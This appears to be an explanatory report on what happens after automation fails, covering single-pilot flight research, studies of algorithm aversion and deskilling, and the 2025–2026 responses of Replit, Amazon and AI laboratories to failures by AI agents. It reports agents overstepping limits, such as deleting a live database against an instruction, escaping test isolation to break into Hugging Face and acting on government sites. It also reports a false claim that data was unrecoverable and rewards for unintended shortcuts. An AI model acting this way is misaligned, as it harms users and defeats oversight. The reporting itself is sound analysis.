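Flying with a single pilot from take-off to landing is much harder, because there would be no second pilot to wake. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite American accident data for 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and in every case the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. On charter and similar commercial flights there were 32 such cases, with 32 deaths, all on aircraft with one pilot. These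 figures are old, but they are the project's best evidence for keeping a second pilot. Some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot is unable to fly or a passenger presses a button.

An airliner that lost its only pilot would need to do much more. It would have to detect the problem almost instantly during take-off or landing, complete or abandon the take-off, choose an airport and land there. In practice, it would have to be able to fly itself. The remaining pilot would then mostly watch the automation and make decisions when something unforeseen happened. Bainbridge warned about this kind of job in 1983, and the researchers raised the same concerns about boredom, fading skills and sudden bursts of work.

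Manufacturers and researchers have proposed several ways to back up a lone pilot. A flight attendant with some training could take over, but airlines would need one on every flight and would have to keep their skills current. A pilot on the ground could assist several aircraft, but would face the same boredom and sudden workload, and would depend on a radio link that someone might jam. If each aircraft had its own ground pilot throughout the flight, the airline would gain nothing because it would still need two pilots.

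### A decision postponed

EASA accepted the researchers' conclusion about solo cruise, saying it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that flying this way with today's cockpits would be as safe as current two-pilot flying. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quoted that conclusion and reported that the agency wanted more research and new technology before going further. The date for a decision on solo cruise has moved from 2027 to 2030. EASA's page on the project still carried the same conclusion in June 2026.

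The conditions for reopening the question are mostly technical. EASA wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces pilots' workload, monitors their alertness and performance, detects incapacitation and protects against security threats. These systems must first prove beneficial in normal flights with two pilots. Airlines would therefore get more automation with the same size crews, and data from those flights could later support a case for smaller ones. EASA says only that the technology "may have the potential" to make smaller crews possible.

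Airbus has an interest in the outcome. In a December 2022 presentation, it called solo cruise "an ambition for long haul flights" and listed aims such as simplifying the cockpit, managing drowsiness and allowing a safe toilet break. In *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025), AFM expected the company to continue its research.

Pilots' organisations welcomed the findings but did not treat them as final. The European Cockpit Association said the idea had stalled "for the time being at least", according to FLYER. The international pilots' federation IFALPA called the findings "not a final verdict" in a statement published in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Pilots have an interest in keeping their jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots. Both sides took part in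 the project's consultations, so neither could easily claim that the researchers had ignored it.

AFM attributed the pause partly to opposition from unions, including the American union ALPA. The evidence for this is indirect. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, calls the topic very sensitive and refers to "rising criticism". EASA asked the researchers to stop promoting their own website, and the final event, planned as public, became a restricted online meeting with 28 participants. The criticism clearly affected how the project communicated, but that doesn't show it affected the findings, which rest on problems that the manufacturers had not yet solved.

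Commercial pressure for solo cruise may also be weaker than the debate suggests. Zon and Roelen found that solo cruise would leave most of an airline's costs unchanged unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they saw no sign that regulators planned to. Airlines would meanwhile have to pay for new equipment and training. Under looser limits, two pilots could cover longer flights and airlines would save more, so relaxing them would be an early sign that solo cruise was coming back.

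### Accidents in the European argument

Neither of the project's two risk assessments names flight 447 or the 737 MAX. Their main objections are that pilots fall ill, get tired, make mistakes and need the toilet, all of which was true before flight 447 crashed in 2009. They come closest to flight 447 in a scenario where the aircraft departs from its intended speed, perhaps because the autopilot has disconnected, and the lone pilot has to respond at once with nobody to check the response. Zon and Roelen therefore require an autopilot that still works after a failure, which flight 447 did not have.

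The accidents may have had effects that the reports don't record, such as making regulators more cautious or strengthening the unions' arguments. But the researchers had enough reason to reach their conclusion without the accidents. A rule already required two pilots, so the industry had to show that one would be as safe, and it could not yet do that.

No comparable rule protected the brokers in New York. Firms could withdraw them without showing that the market would work as well afterwards, and most of the jobs disappeared before anyone measured what the remaining brokers contributed. If regulators had required proof that prices would be as good without the floor, Hu and Murphy's results would have supported closing it, while Brogaard and colleagues' results would have supported keeping it open.

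## Experiments on trust and skill after automation fails

People who call for bringing operators back assume that people stop trusting a machine after it fails, and that operators can still do the work it took over. Psychologists have tested the first assumption on thousands of volunteers. Evidence on the second comes from much smaller groups of airline pilots and doctors.

### Betting against a better forecaster

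In the best-known experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a person who made bigger ones. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five studies with 2,367 participants in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first, 361 volunteers at a university laboratory played admissions officers and used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how real business students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

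The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups. One saw the model's predictions for 15 students and the true results. Another made its own predictions and learned the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model was the better choice for every group. People's predictions in the student task were 15 to 29 per cent further from the truth than the model's. When participants in two other studies ranked American states by number of airline passengers, their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. But in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not.

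The published test statistics imply that, among people who had watched both forecasters, the share choosing the model fell by at most about 41 percentage points in the first study, and by at most 13 and 16 points in the two airline studies. The effect was therefore smaller where the model's lead was larger, though the tasks also differed in other ways. About 83 per cent of these people had seen the model do better. When the researchers left out the rest, the drop remained statistically significant in three of the four studies.

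This loss of confidence was partly a reasonable correction. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got about six right. But participants were wrong to hold errors against the model more than against people. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it in every study, while seeing a person's results lowered confidence in that person in only one.

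In the last study, volunteers chose between the model and another participant. They backed the model more often than volunteers in the earlier studies, who chose between the model and themselves. Comparing separate experiments is less reliable than comparing groups within one, but Dietvorst and colleagues took the difference as a sign that the aversion may be stronger in people whose judgement the algorithm might replace. If so, pilots and train operators would react more strongly to a failure than their passengers would.

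### Trust before a failure

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation*. Across six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when it came from an algorithm. The researchers noted earlier evidence that people turn to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err, so both sets of findings can be right. The control groups of Dietvorst and colleagues also started with more confidence in the model than in the human forecaster. People may trust machines by default and withdraw that trust after a visible error. If so, a system's first publicised failure would reduce trust the most.

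Recent reviews suggest that the type of task matters too. Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI aversion or appreciation* that people prefer AI only when they think it more capable than a person and see no need for personal treatment. As examples, MIT Sloan (2025), which employs one of the researchers, says that people readily choose AI for stock forecasts but often don't for medical diagnosis. On this account, an accident weakens the preference for a machine by making it seem less capable. A repair that restored belief in its capability would restore the preference too, at least for tasks where nobody wants personal treatment, which probably include flying an airliner and routing share orders.

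Consumers' average aversion to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found that consumers responded less favourably to AI by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If responses follow a bell curve, a typical person offered AI responds less favourably than about 58 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. They also describe the resistance as rapidly evolving and often an artefact of how researchers study it. A general dislike of AI is therefore too weak to explain much, and the effect of having seen a particular system fail is more relevant to accidents.

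### A little control restores use

People who distrust a system after it makes an error don't necessarily want the whole task back. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey told volunteers a forecasting model's average error, then offered some of them the option of changing its forecasts slightly.

| Task | Participants | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could change it within limits |
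|---|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores, in a laboratory | 288 | 32% | 73–76% |
| Airline passengers by state, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75–77% |
| Students' test scores, online | 816 | 47% | 68–71% |

The amount of control made little difference to whether people chose the model. In the third study, 71 per cent chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 68 per cent when the limit was two. Most people did not adjust the forecasts by the full amount allowed.

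A fourth study, with 818 people, looked at what happens after errors. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged for ten rounds, and the others could adjust them. When the participants learned how far off the forecasts had been, only the first half became significantly less satisfied and less confident. For the next ten rounds, 12 per cent of that half chose to rely on the model alone, compared with 30 per cent of those who could adjust its forecasts in the first ten.

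These results favour a token approval step over reversing automation. A company that wants customers or staff to accept a system again can give them a little control, which seems to work almost as well as giving them a lot. Limiting their control can also reduce errors. In the second round of the fourth study, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who used the model alone. People who adjusted freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored the model by 24.5. Small adjustments did little harm because they changed little, but for the same reason they could not have corrected a serious fault in the model.

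Each experiment took place in a single sitting, so none measured whether distrust lasts for days or months. The recovery of trust probably depends on whether people keep using the system. People who go back to their own judgement no longer see the machine succeed, and have no occasion to learn that its makers have fixed it. Passengers who must ride an automatic train every morning continue to see it work. If so, trust would recover faster in services without an alternative, where people have the least say in whether the automation continues.

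### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Whether operators can still do the work depends on which part of it they have stopped doing. A 1971 experiment trained pilots to fly on instruments and then kept them from flying for four months. They kept most of their skill at handling the controls but became much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* whether pilots who fly constantly but leave the work to automation show the same pattern.

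Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, spent about five hours in a full simulator. They flew an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with different amounts of automation. Only two said they ever practised with all the automatic aids switched off, yet the group handled the aircraft fairly well. During the arrival, the pilots missed 8 per cent of their assigned speeds on autopilot, 23 per cent when they steered by hand following the flight director's cues, and 15 per cent with neither aid. The differences were not statistically significant.

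The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. The researchers switched off the flight management computer, which follows the planned route, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon. None of them practised this on ordinary flights.

| Task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning in the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
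| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Turning to the right heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they had trouble following the chart and anticipating the next step. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating the mental picture needed for this was "flat-out intellectual work".

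The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after disabling the system that would have announced them. In one, they blocked the sensors so that every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong, much as ice probably did on flight 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning no more than twice, and the others between four and 13 times. Pilots whose airlines at least sometimes had them practise handling puzzling instrument readings did no better. This suggests that the simulator sessions regulators required after flight 447 may not help much if they rehearse only a few familiar failures.

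Casner and colleagues suspected that skills fade when pilots stop following what the automation is doing. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time on autopilot and 7 per cent of the time when they flew without aids. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), but with 16 pilots the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

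The study had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it cannot prove that automation caused the weak skills it found. The flights were also harder than real ones because the simulator copilot carried out orders but had instructions not to point out mistakes. A real copilot might have caught some of them.

### Endoscopists without their AI

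A Polish study does have a measurement from before the automation arrived. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres that introduced software to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. It compared examinations that doctors still did without the software with those from before its introduction, using the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

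Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before AI software was introduced. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients examined without the software. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 28 years.

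The study is observational because nobody assigned doctors or patients at random to the before and after periods. Anything else that changed between the two could have caused the drop, including the season or the kind of patient. More of the later patients were men, but men are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference can't explain the drop. When the researchers adjusted for such differences, the estimated effect became slightly larger. Zhou was also concerned that the paper did not report how long the doctors spent looking while withdrawing the instrument, which strongly affects what they find, and that it was unclear whether the later patients examined without the software were chosen at random.

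Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months seems a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like after 28 years of experience. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suggested that doctors may put less effort into their own decisions once AI is in use. Zhou cites an experiment in which viewers' eyes moved less over colonoscopy videos when software marked growths for them. Lower effort or a changed habit of looking should be easier to reverse than lost skill, perhaps within weeks, so the distinction matters to anyone planning to switch such software off.

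*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this kind of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. In Kraków, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who learned with the software did better in their later examinations, as they report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Their study was also observational and covered only six doctors. Both results could be true, since beginners may learn from seeing growths pointed out while experienced doctors may pay less attention.

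### Taking back a task one has stopped practising

If people distrust automation after it fails and have also become worse at working without it, they will want control back when they are least able to use it, as Bainbridge's account of operators who only monitor would suggest. The Polish clinics would need to compare the tool with doctors who had grown used to it. If the clinics switched it off after an error, and the drop in doctors' unaided detection was real, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than before the clinics introduced it. Patients could then be worse off than if the clinics had never bought it.

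How much this matters depends on the task. Casner's pilots could still steer, so operators may be able to immediately resume a task that consists mainly of practised movements, such as driving a train. It is riskier to hand back a task that requires them to keep track of a complicated situation, as they must when automation fails unexpectedly.

Operators' skills presumably improve again once they do the work every day. A company that intends to keep its returned operators but judges them by their first few months would therefore see them at their worst. It might conclude that the automation had been better and remove them again, even if nobody had forgotten the accident. None of these studies measured how long relearning takes.

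None of these experiments measured both distrust and skill in the same people. The volunteers who rejected the forecasting model had no professional skill to lose, and nobody asked the pilots or the doctors whether they wanted the automation switched off. Professionals who know they are out of practice might prefer to keep the automation.

### From volunteers to organisations

The forecasting experiments are a poor guide to what firms do, partly because distrust cost the volunteers so little. In the first study, the average person would have earned $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own, so choosing their own cost 40 cents. A firm that brings back a round-the-clock operator has to pay several salaries. On the other hand, the model's errors were mild compared with an accident that kills someone or loses $460 million, which might produce a stronger and longer-lasting reaction.

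Some evidence suggests that organisations resist algorithms too. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although the firms that did made fewer errors. The survey doesn't show whether an earlier failure had put the others off, and some may never have tried one.

Public distrust can also affect an organisation from outside. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, warn that officials who want to use algorithms in federal agencies might face serious public resistance. At Michigan's unemployment agency, a lawsuit and press coverage supported such resistance. People who merely feel uneasy about a system lack these means of applying pressure. Airline passengers, for example, can't choose how much of a flight the autopilot handles, and most never learn which software their airline uses.

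Timing is another obstacle. Washington's Metro acted within days of the Fort Totten crash, while distrust was at its height. The American rules on pilot training took ten years to become compulsory, and by then probably few passengers still thought about the crashes when they boarded.

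## AI coding agents in production: what companies changed after failures

Software companies can change their rules within days of a failure, while people are still angry about it. Since July 2025, Replit and Amazon have both had to respond to failures involving AI coding agents, which write and run code. Replit mainly restricted what its agent could access. Amazon added human review, some of it reportedly temporary, but kept encouraging its engineers to use AI, and by late 2026 it was promoting automated checks.

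### Replit's deleted database

Replit's customers build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 one of them, the software investor Jason Lemkin, was using it to build a database of business contacts. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Its replies wrongly stated that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it.

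Lemkin's instruction was weaker than an approval step because nothing in Replit's system enforced it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes within days. The most important was to separate the database an agent uses during development from the live one, which narrowed the agent's permissions. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it touch their code, and an easier way to restore a project from backups. Backups limit the damage from a mistake but don't prevent it. Replit did not add a second person to check the agent's work, and many of its customers have no colleague who could.

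Replit soon gave its agent more independence than before. In September 2025 it released Agent 3, which it advertised as able to work unattended for 200 minutes, ten times as long as the previous version. The narrower permissions may have made this easier, since an agent that can't reach live data does less harm when nobody is watching.

### Thirteen hours without a cost calculator

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Kiro deleted and recreated the system's environment, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The Decoder reported that the interruption affected one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

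Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured access, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", although it had earlier told the newspaper that a second incident had not touched a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the second incident was internal.

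The safeguards that failed included two approval steps. Amazon says that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but the engineer in the December incident had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*) that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers in both incidents did not need it.

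Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This is the best-documented approval step in the case because Amazon announced it itself, but it mostly closed a gap in an existing practice. It also appears to cover access to the system, not each action taken there. If so, once a colleague had approved an engineer's access, Kiro could still delete something without further peer review.

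Amazon's explanation is plausible, but it leaves out why the permissions mattered so much. The agent deleted a whole environment to make a change, which an engineer with the same excessive access would probably have hesitated to do. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, whether the access or the agent was more to blame.

### The March outages and a disputed rule

Amazon's retail website had several outages in early March 2026. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reported that the site and app were down for nearly six hours after a software error, and customers could not complete purchases or see prices. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technology, emailed staff that the site's availability had "not been good recently" and made a normally optional weekly meeting mandatory.

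An Amazon briefing for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. The Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing, and the later one omitted the reference to AI, according to Fortune (2026). The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* notes that Amazon had always reviewed code, but a separate requirement for AI's output was new.

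Amazon denied this, saying it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It said only one of the incidents had involved AI, and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon had since updated its guidance to staff, a change that most resembles retraining.

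In the same post, Amazon called the cause of that one incident "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. The wiki was wrong before the tool read it, and an engineer reading the page directly might have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed how old the page was. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about the company, was sceptical of the distinction between advice from AI and code written by it.

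NDTV, citing documents obtained by Business Insider, reported that Treadwell also announced a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems whose failure could directly affect customers. He called the practices temporary and said they would introduce "controlled friction". Business Insider reported that engineers would need two people to review changes to these systems, and that Treadwell also promised longer-lasting automated safeguards.

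The reset may explain how Amazon could deny the sign-off rule while its engineers faced more review. A rule that covers every change to an important system isn't specific to AI, even if AI-assisted changes prompted it. This is a guess, since Amazon has not explained the difference. It is also possible that managers discussed the sign-off rule but never introduced it.

Staffing could also have contributed to the outages. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and engineers told the Financial Times that they were dealing with more urgent incidents as a result, which Amazon disputes. Large outages also happen without AI. In November 2026, Microsoft's office services failed worldwide for about a day, and a fault in a telecommunications network stopped all departing flights in the United States for over four hours. Routine system changes set off both failures, and Roda notes in *When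 nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked either one to AI.

### What happened after 90 days

The reset would have ended around the second week of June if it began when the press reported it. Amazon does not appear to have announced whether it then kept the extra reviews, dropped them or replaced them with software. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* interpreted the March response as putting people back in charge after years of pushing for efficiency, but if Amazon did what Treadwell's document described, they would have been back in charge for only 90 days.

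Amazon's later statements and actions suggest that extra human review did not become its general policy. It never stopped the automation, unlike the AI laboratories that paused training in 2026. In April, during the reset, its retail division was tracking engineers' monthly use of AI tools, according to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*. In May the company closed an unofficial leaderboard that ranked employees by how much AI they used, and Treadwell told staff not to use AI for its own sake. The May changes were a response to wasted money rather than a retreat from automation.

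In June Eric Brandwine, a vice president in Amazon's security division, argued against relying on people to approve an agent's every step. Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului* reports his reasoning that someone who has to click "approve" dozens or hundreds of times a day checks carefully at first and later does it by reflex. The same thing probably happened to the Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings. Brandwine wanted to require human approval only when absolutely necessary, limit agents' permissions and have software block high-risk actions.

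Brandwine's alternative still makes a person responsible. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf. The person who deployed an agent answers for any outage it causes. This could make engineers more careful about what they let agents do. It also resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, because the person takes the blame for an action they neither performed nor approved. IBM made a similar objection to the approach Brandwine was criticising, calling it "liability laundering".

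The amount of code also makes human review harder to sustain. InfoCom's *McLaren Stanley (Amazon): Η AI δεν αντικαθιστά τους προγραμματιστές* (2026) reports that releases to production rose 4.5 times on average in Amazon's pilot teams. Suppose that a senior engineer had been reviewing 20 changes a week at 20 minutes each, or just under seven hours' work. With 4.5 times as many changes, the same care would take 30 hours. An engineer who kept to the original seven hours would have less than five minutes per change. (Releases and changes are different things, so this is only a rough guide.)

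Stanley, a senior engineer who works on Amazon's shopping apps, told Computertrends in *McLaren Stanley (Amazon): AI programátory nenahrazuje, ale mění jejich roli* that to keep up quality at that speed, his teams had to pay more attention to automated tests that run every time someone saves code.

In October Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026) presented the change in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* as a move towards judging results over tools. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that engineers may now tell their managers when AI doesn't help with a task, but that the company kept its measures of AI adoption and asked managers to find out why the lightest users weren't using it more.

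At a conference in December, Amazon said that teams which had reorganised their work around agents were releasing code a median of four times faster, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2*. Amazon sells these tools and gave no details of the study behind the figure. It also introduced Project C2, which Brooker's *Project C2* (2026) describes as a way to find rare bugs. An agent writes a formal description of what a program should do, checks the code against it, and writes tests to confirm each suspected bug. Amazon said the technique had found nearly 800 reproducible bugs in 22 widely used open-source databases and storage systems.

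Project C2 could take over some of a human reviewer's work, but it would probably not have prevented either of Amazon's known AI-related failures, because neither was a bug in a program. In December 2025 an agent had permission to delete something it should not have been able to delete, and in March an engineer believed bad advice.

### Sorting the changes

| Company and date | Change | Kind | Status |
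|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Separate development and live databases | Narrower permissions | Announced by Replit |
| Replit, July 2025 | Planning mode that leaves code untouched | Narrower permissions, if the user turns it on | Announced by Replit |
| Amazon, after December 2025 | Peer review for access to live systems | Approval step | Confirmed by Amazon |
| Amazon, March 2026 | Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes | Approval step | Reported; Amazon denies it |
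| Amazon, March 2026 | Extra review of about 335 retail systems for 90 days | Mostly approval step | Reported; outcome unknown |
| Amazon, by June 2026 | Limited permissions for agents | Narrower permissions | Advocated by Amazon; extent unknown |
| Amazon, by June 2026 | Automatic blocks on high-risk actions | Automated control | Advocated by Amazon; extent unknown |

Amazon added approval steps soon after the failures. It could introduce them at once because asking a colleague to review a change requires no new software. Limiting what an agent can do takes longer, because someone has to work out what each agent needs. The approval steps may therefore have been a stopgap until software limits were ready, and Treadwell reportedly described the reset that way. Amazon has not announced an end date for the peer review rule, so it may last.

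### How often users let agents act alone

Company rules may differ from what people do. The best data on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. By default, the agent asks before actions such as editing files or running commands, but users can turn on automatic approval. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

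Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic inferred that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. Bainbridge thought people were bad at this kind of monitoring, although a programmer who is interested in the result may pay more attention than someone watching a quiet control panel.

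The comparison may overstate how much individual users change. People reluctant to hand over control may stop using the tool before their 750th session, which would leave a larger share of willing users in the experienced group. Anthropic's figures also describe only one product, so they may not apply to engineers at a company with rules like Amazon's.

In March 2026, the month of Amazon's outages, Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Users may still have been reading the requests, since most are probably harmless and deserve approval. A better test would insert some harmful requests and measure how often users approved them. Anthropic treated the figure as a sign of fatigue and responded with software that screens the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. In Anthropic's own tests, the software missed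 about 17 per cent of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and nobody has shown whether a tired user would catch more.

Companies describe stricter policies for AI agents. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) covers a theCUBE Research study of 25 technology and security leaders. Nineteen had agents in production, and none of those 19 let agents take high-risk actions without a person's involvement. With so few respondents, the true share of companies that allow it could be as high as 15 per cent. The answers also describe policies, which may not cover everyone they should. Amazon had a second-person approval policy in December 2025, but it did not apply to the engineers who needed it. Only four of the 25 leaders had tested how they would handle an incident involving an AI system or agent.

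There is no good evidence that approvals rose after the incidents. Anthropic's study compared users by experience, not by date, and came out in February 2026, before the March outages. Its figures on unattended work do cover months after Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Users were letting the agent work longer on its own, though they may not have known about the deletion. To show whether incidents make users more cautious, a developer would have to publish the weekly share of actions that users approved by hand before and after a widely reported failure.

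### Meta's human callers

People can also return to a task because the agent isn't good enough at it. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can telephone American businesses to book appointments, check whether a product is in stock or get quotes from contractors. In 2026 Meta tested a "human concierge" with half of its employees, in which a trained contractor could make a call that Muse could not complete. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, drawing on a Reuters report, describes an insurance company that repeatedly hung up after recognising an AI caller. In tests, human callers succeeded 95 to 98 per cent of the time, more often than the agent did alone.

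People returned because users want the call completed, not because of an accident. A company's reason to keep paying the callers therefore doesn't depend on memories of a disaster, but it could still disappear if the agent improves or more businesses agree to speak to it. Meta said it was working with merchants on the feature and would release it only once it was ready.

Google had used people in a similar way for Duplex, an earlier system that phoned restaurants and other businesses. In 2019 about a quarter of its calls began with a human caller, and people had to step in on 15 per cent of the rest, so a person was involved in about 36 per cent of all calls. When Google taught Duplex a new kind of task, experienced operators supervised it only until it reached the required quality.

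Human callers also create risks. Meta's employees worried that contractors would hear private information, and one reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call. An approval step for a coding agent creates a similar privacy risk when the reviewer sees data that only the agent would otherwise have handled.

Ford also rehired engineers after AI failed to match their experience, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. Amazon, by contrast, plans to make it harder for warehouse managers to override an AI system that advises how many workers each area needs. Managers kept overriding it because they thought it misjudged urgency and ignored differences between workers, but Amazon concluded that the system couldn't deliver its benefits unless they followed its advice.

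## AI laboratories' pauses in 2026 after agents acted without authorisation

Amazon kept its agents running after its failures, but two AI laboratories stopped some of theirs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused training of its most capable models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, and Anthropic halted some of its tests and training. When OpenAI's training restarted, software did more of the monitoring and stopping than before. Staff gained some power to approve or halt work, and both companies gave outside evaluators access.

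### The incidents of July and September

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the break-in (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026). OpenAI had been monitoring its models, but not every run in which they could use tools.

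OpenAI's investigation also found that its training may have encouraged such behaviour. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), models had sometimes earned rewards after reaching a goal by unintended means. This gave OpenAI a reason to stop training as well as testing.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

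In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, which the company said it contained. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal government websites. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

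### What stopped, and for how long

| Date in 2026 | Company | What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Varied | OpenAI cleared each type of work separately |
| By 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training | Training partly resumed |
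| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Resumed with stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Start delayed | Began after smaller test runs |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
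| Late September | OpenAI | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Release cancelled |
| November | Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January if Anthropic is satisfied with its safety work |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI described its first training pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, gives 28 August as the restart date for the largest run. Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

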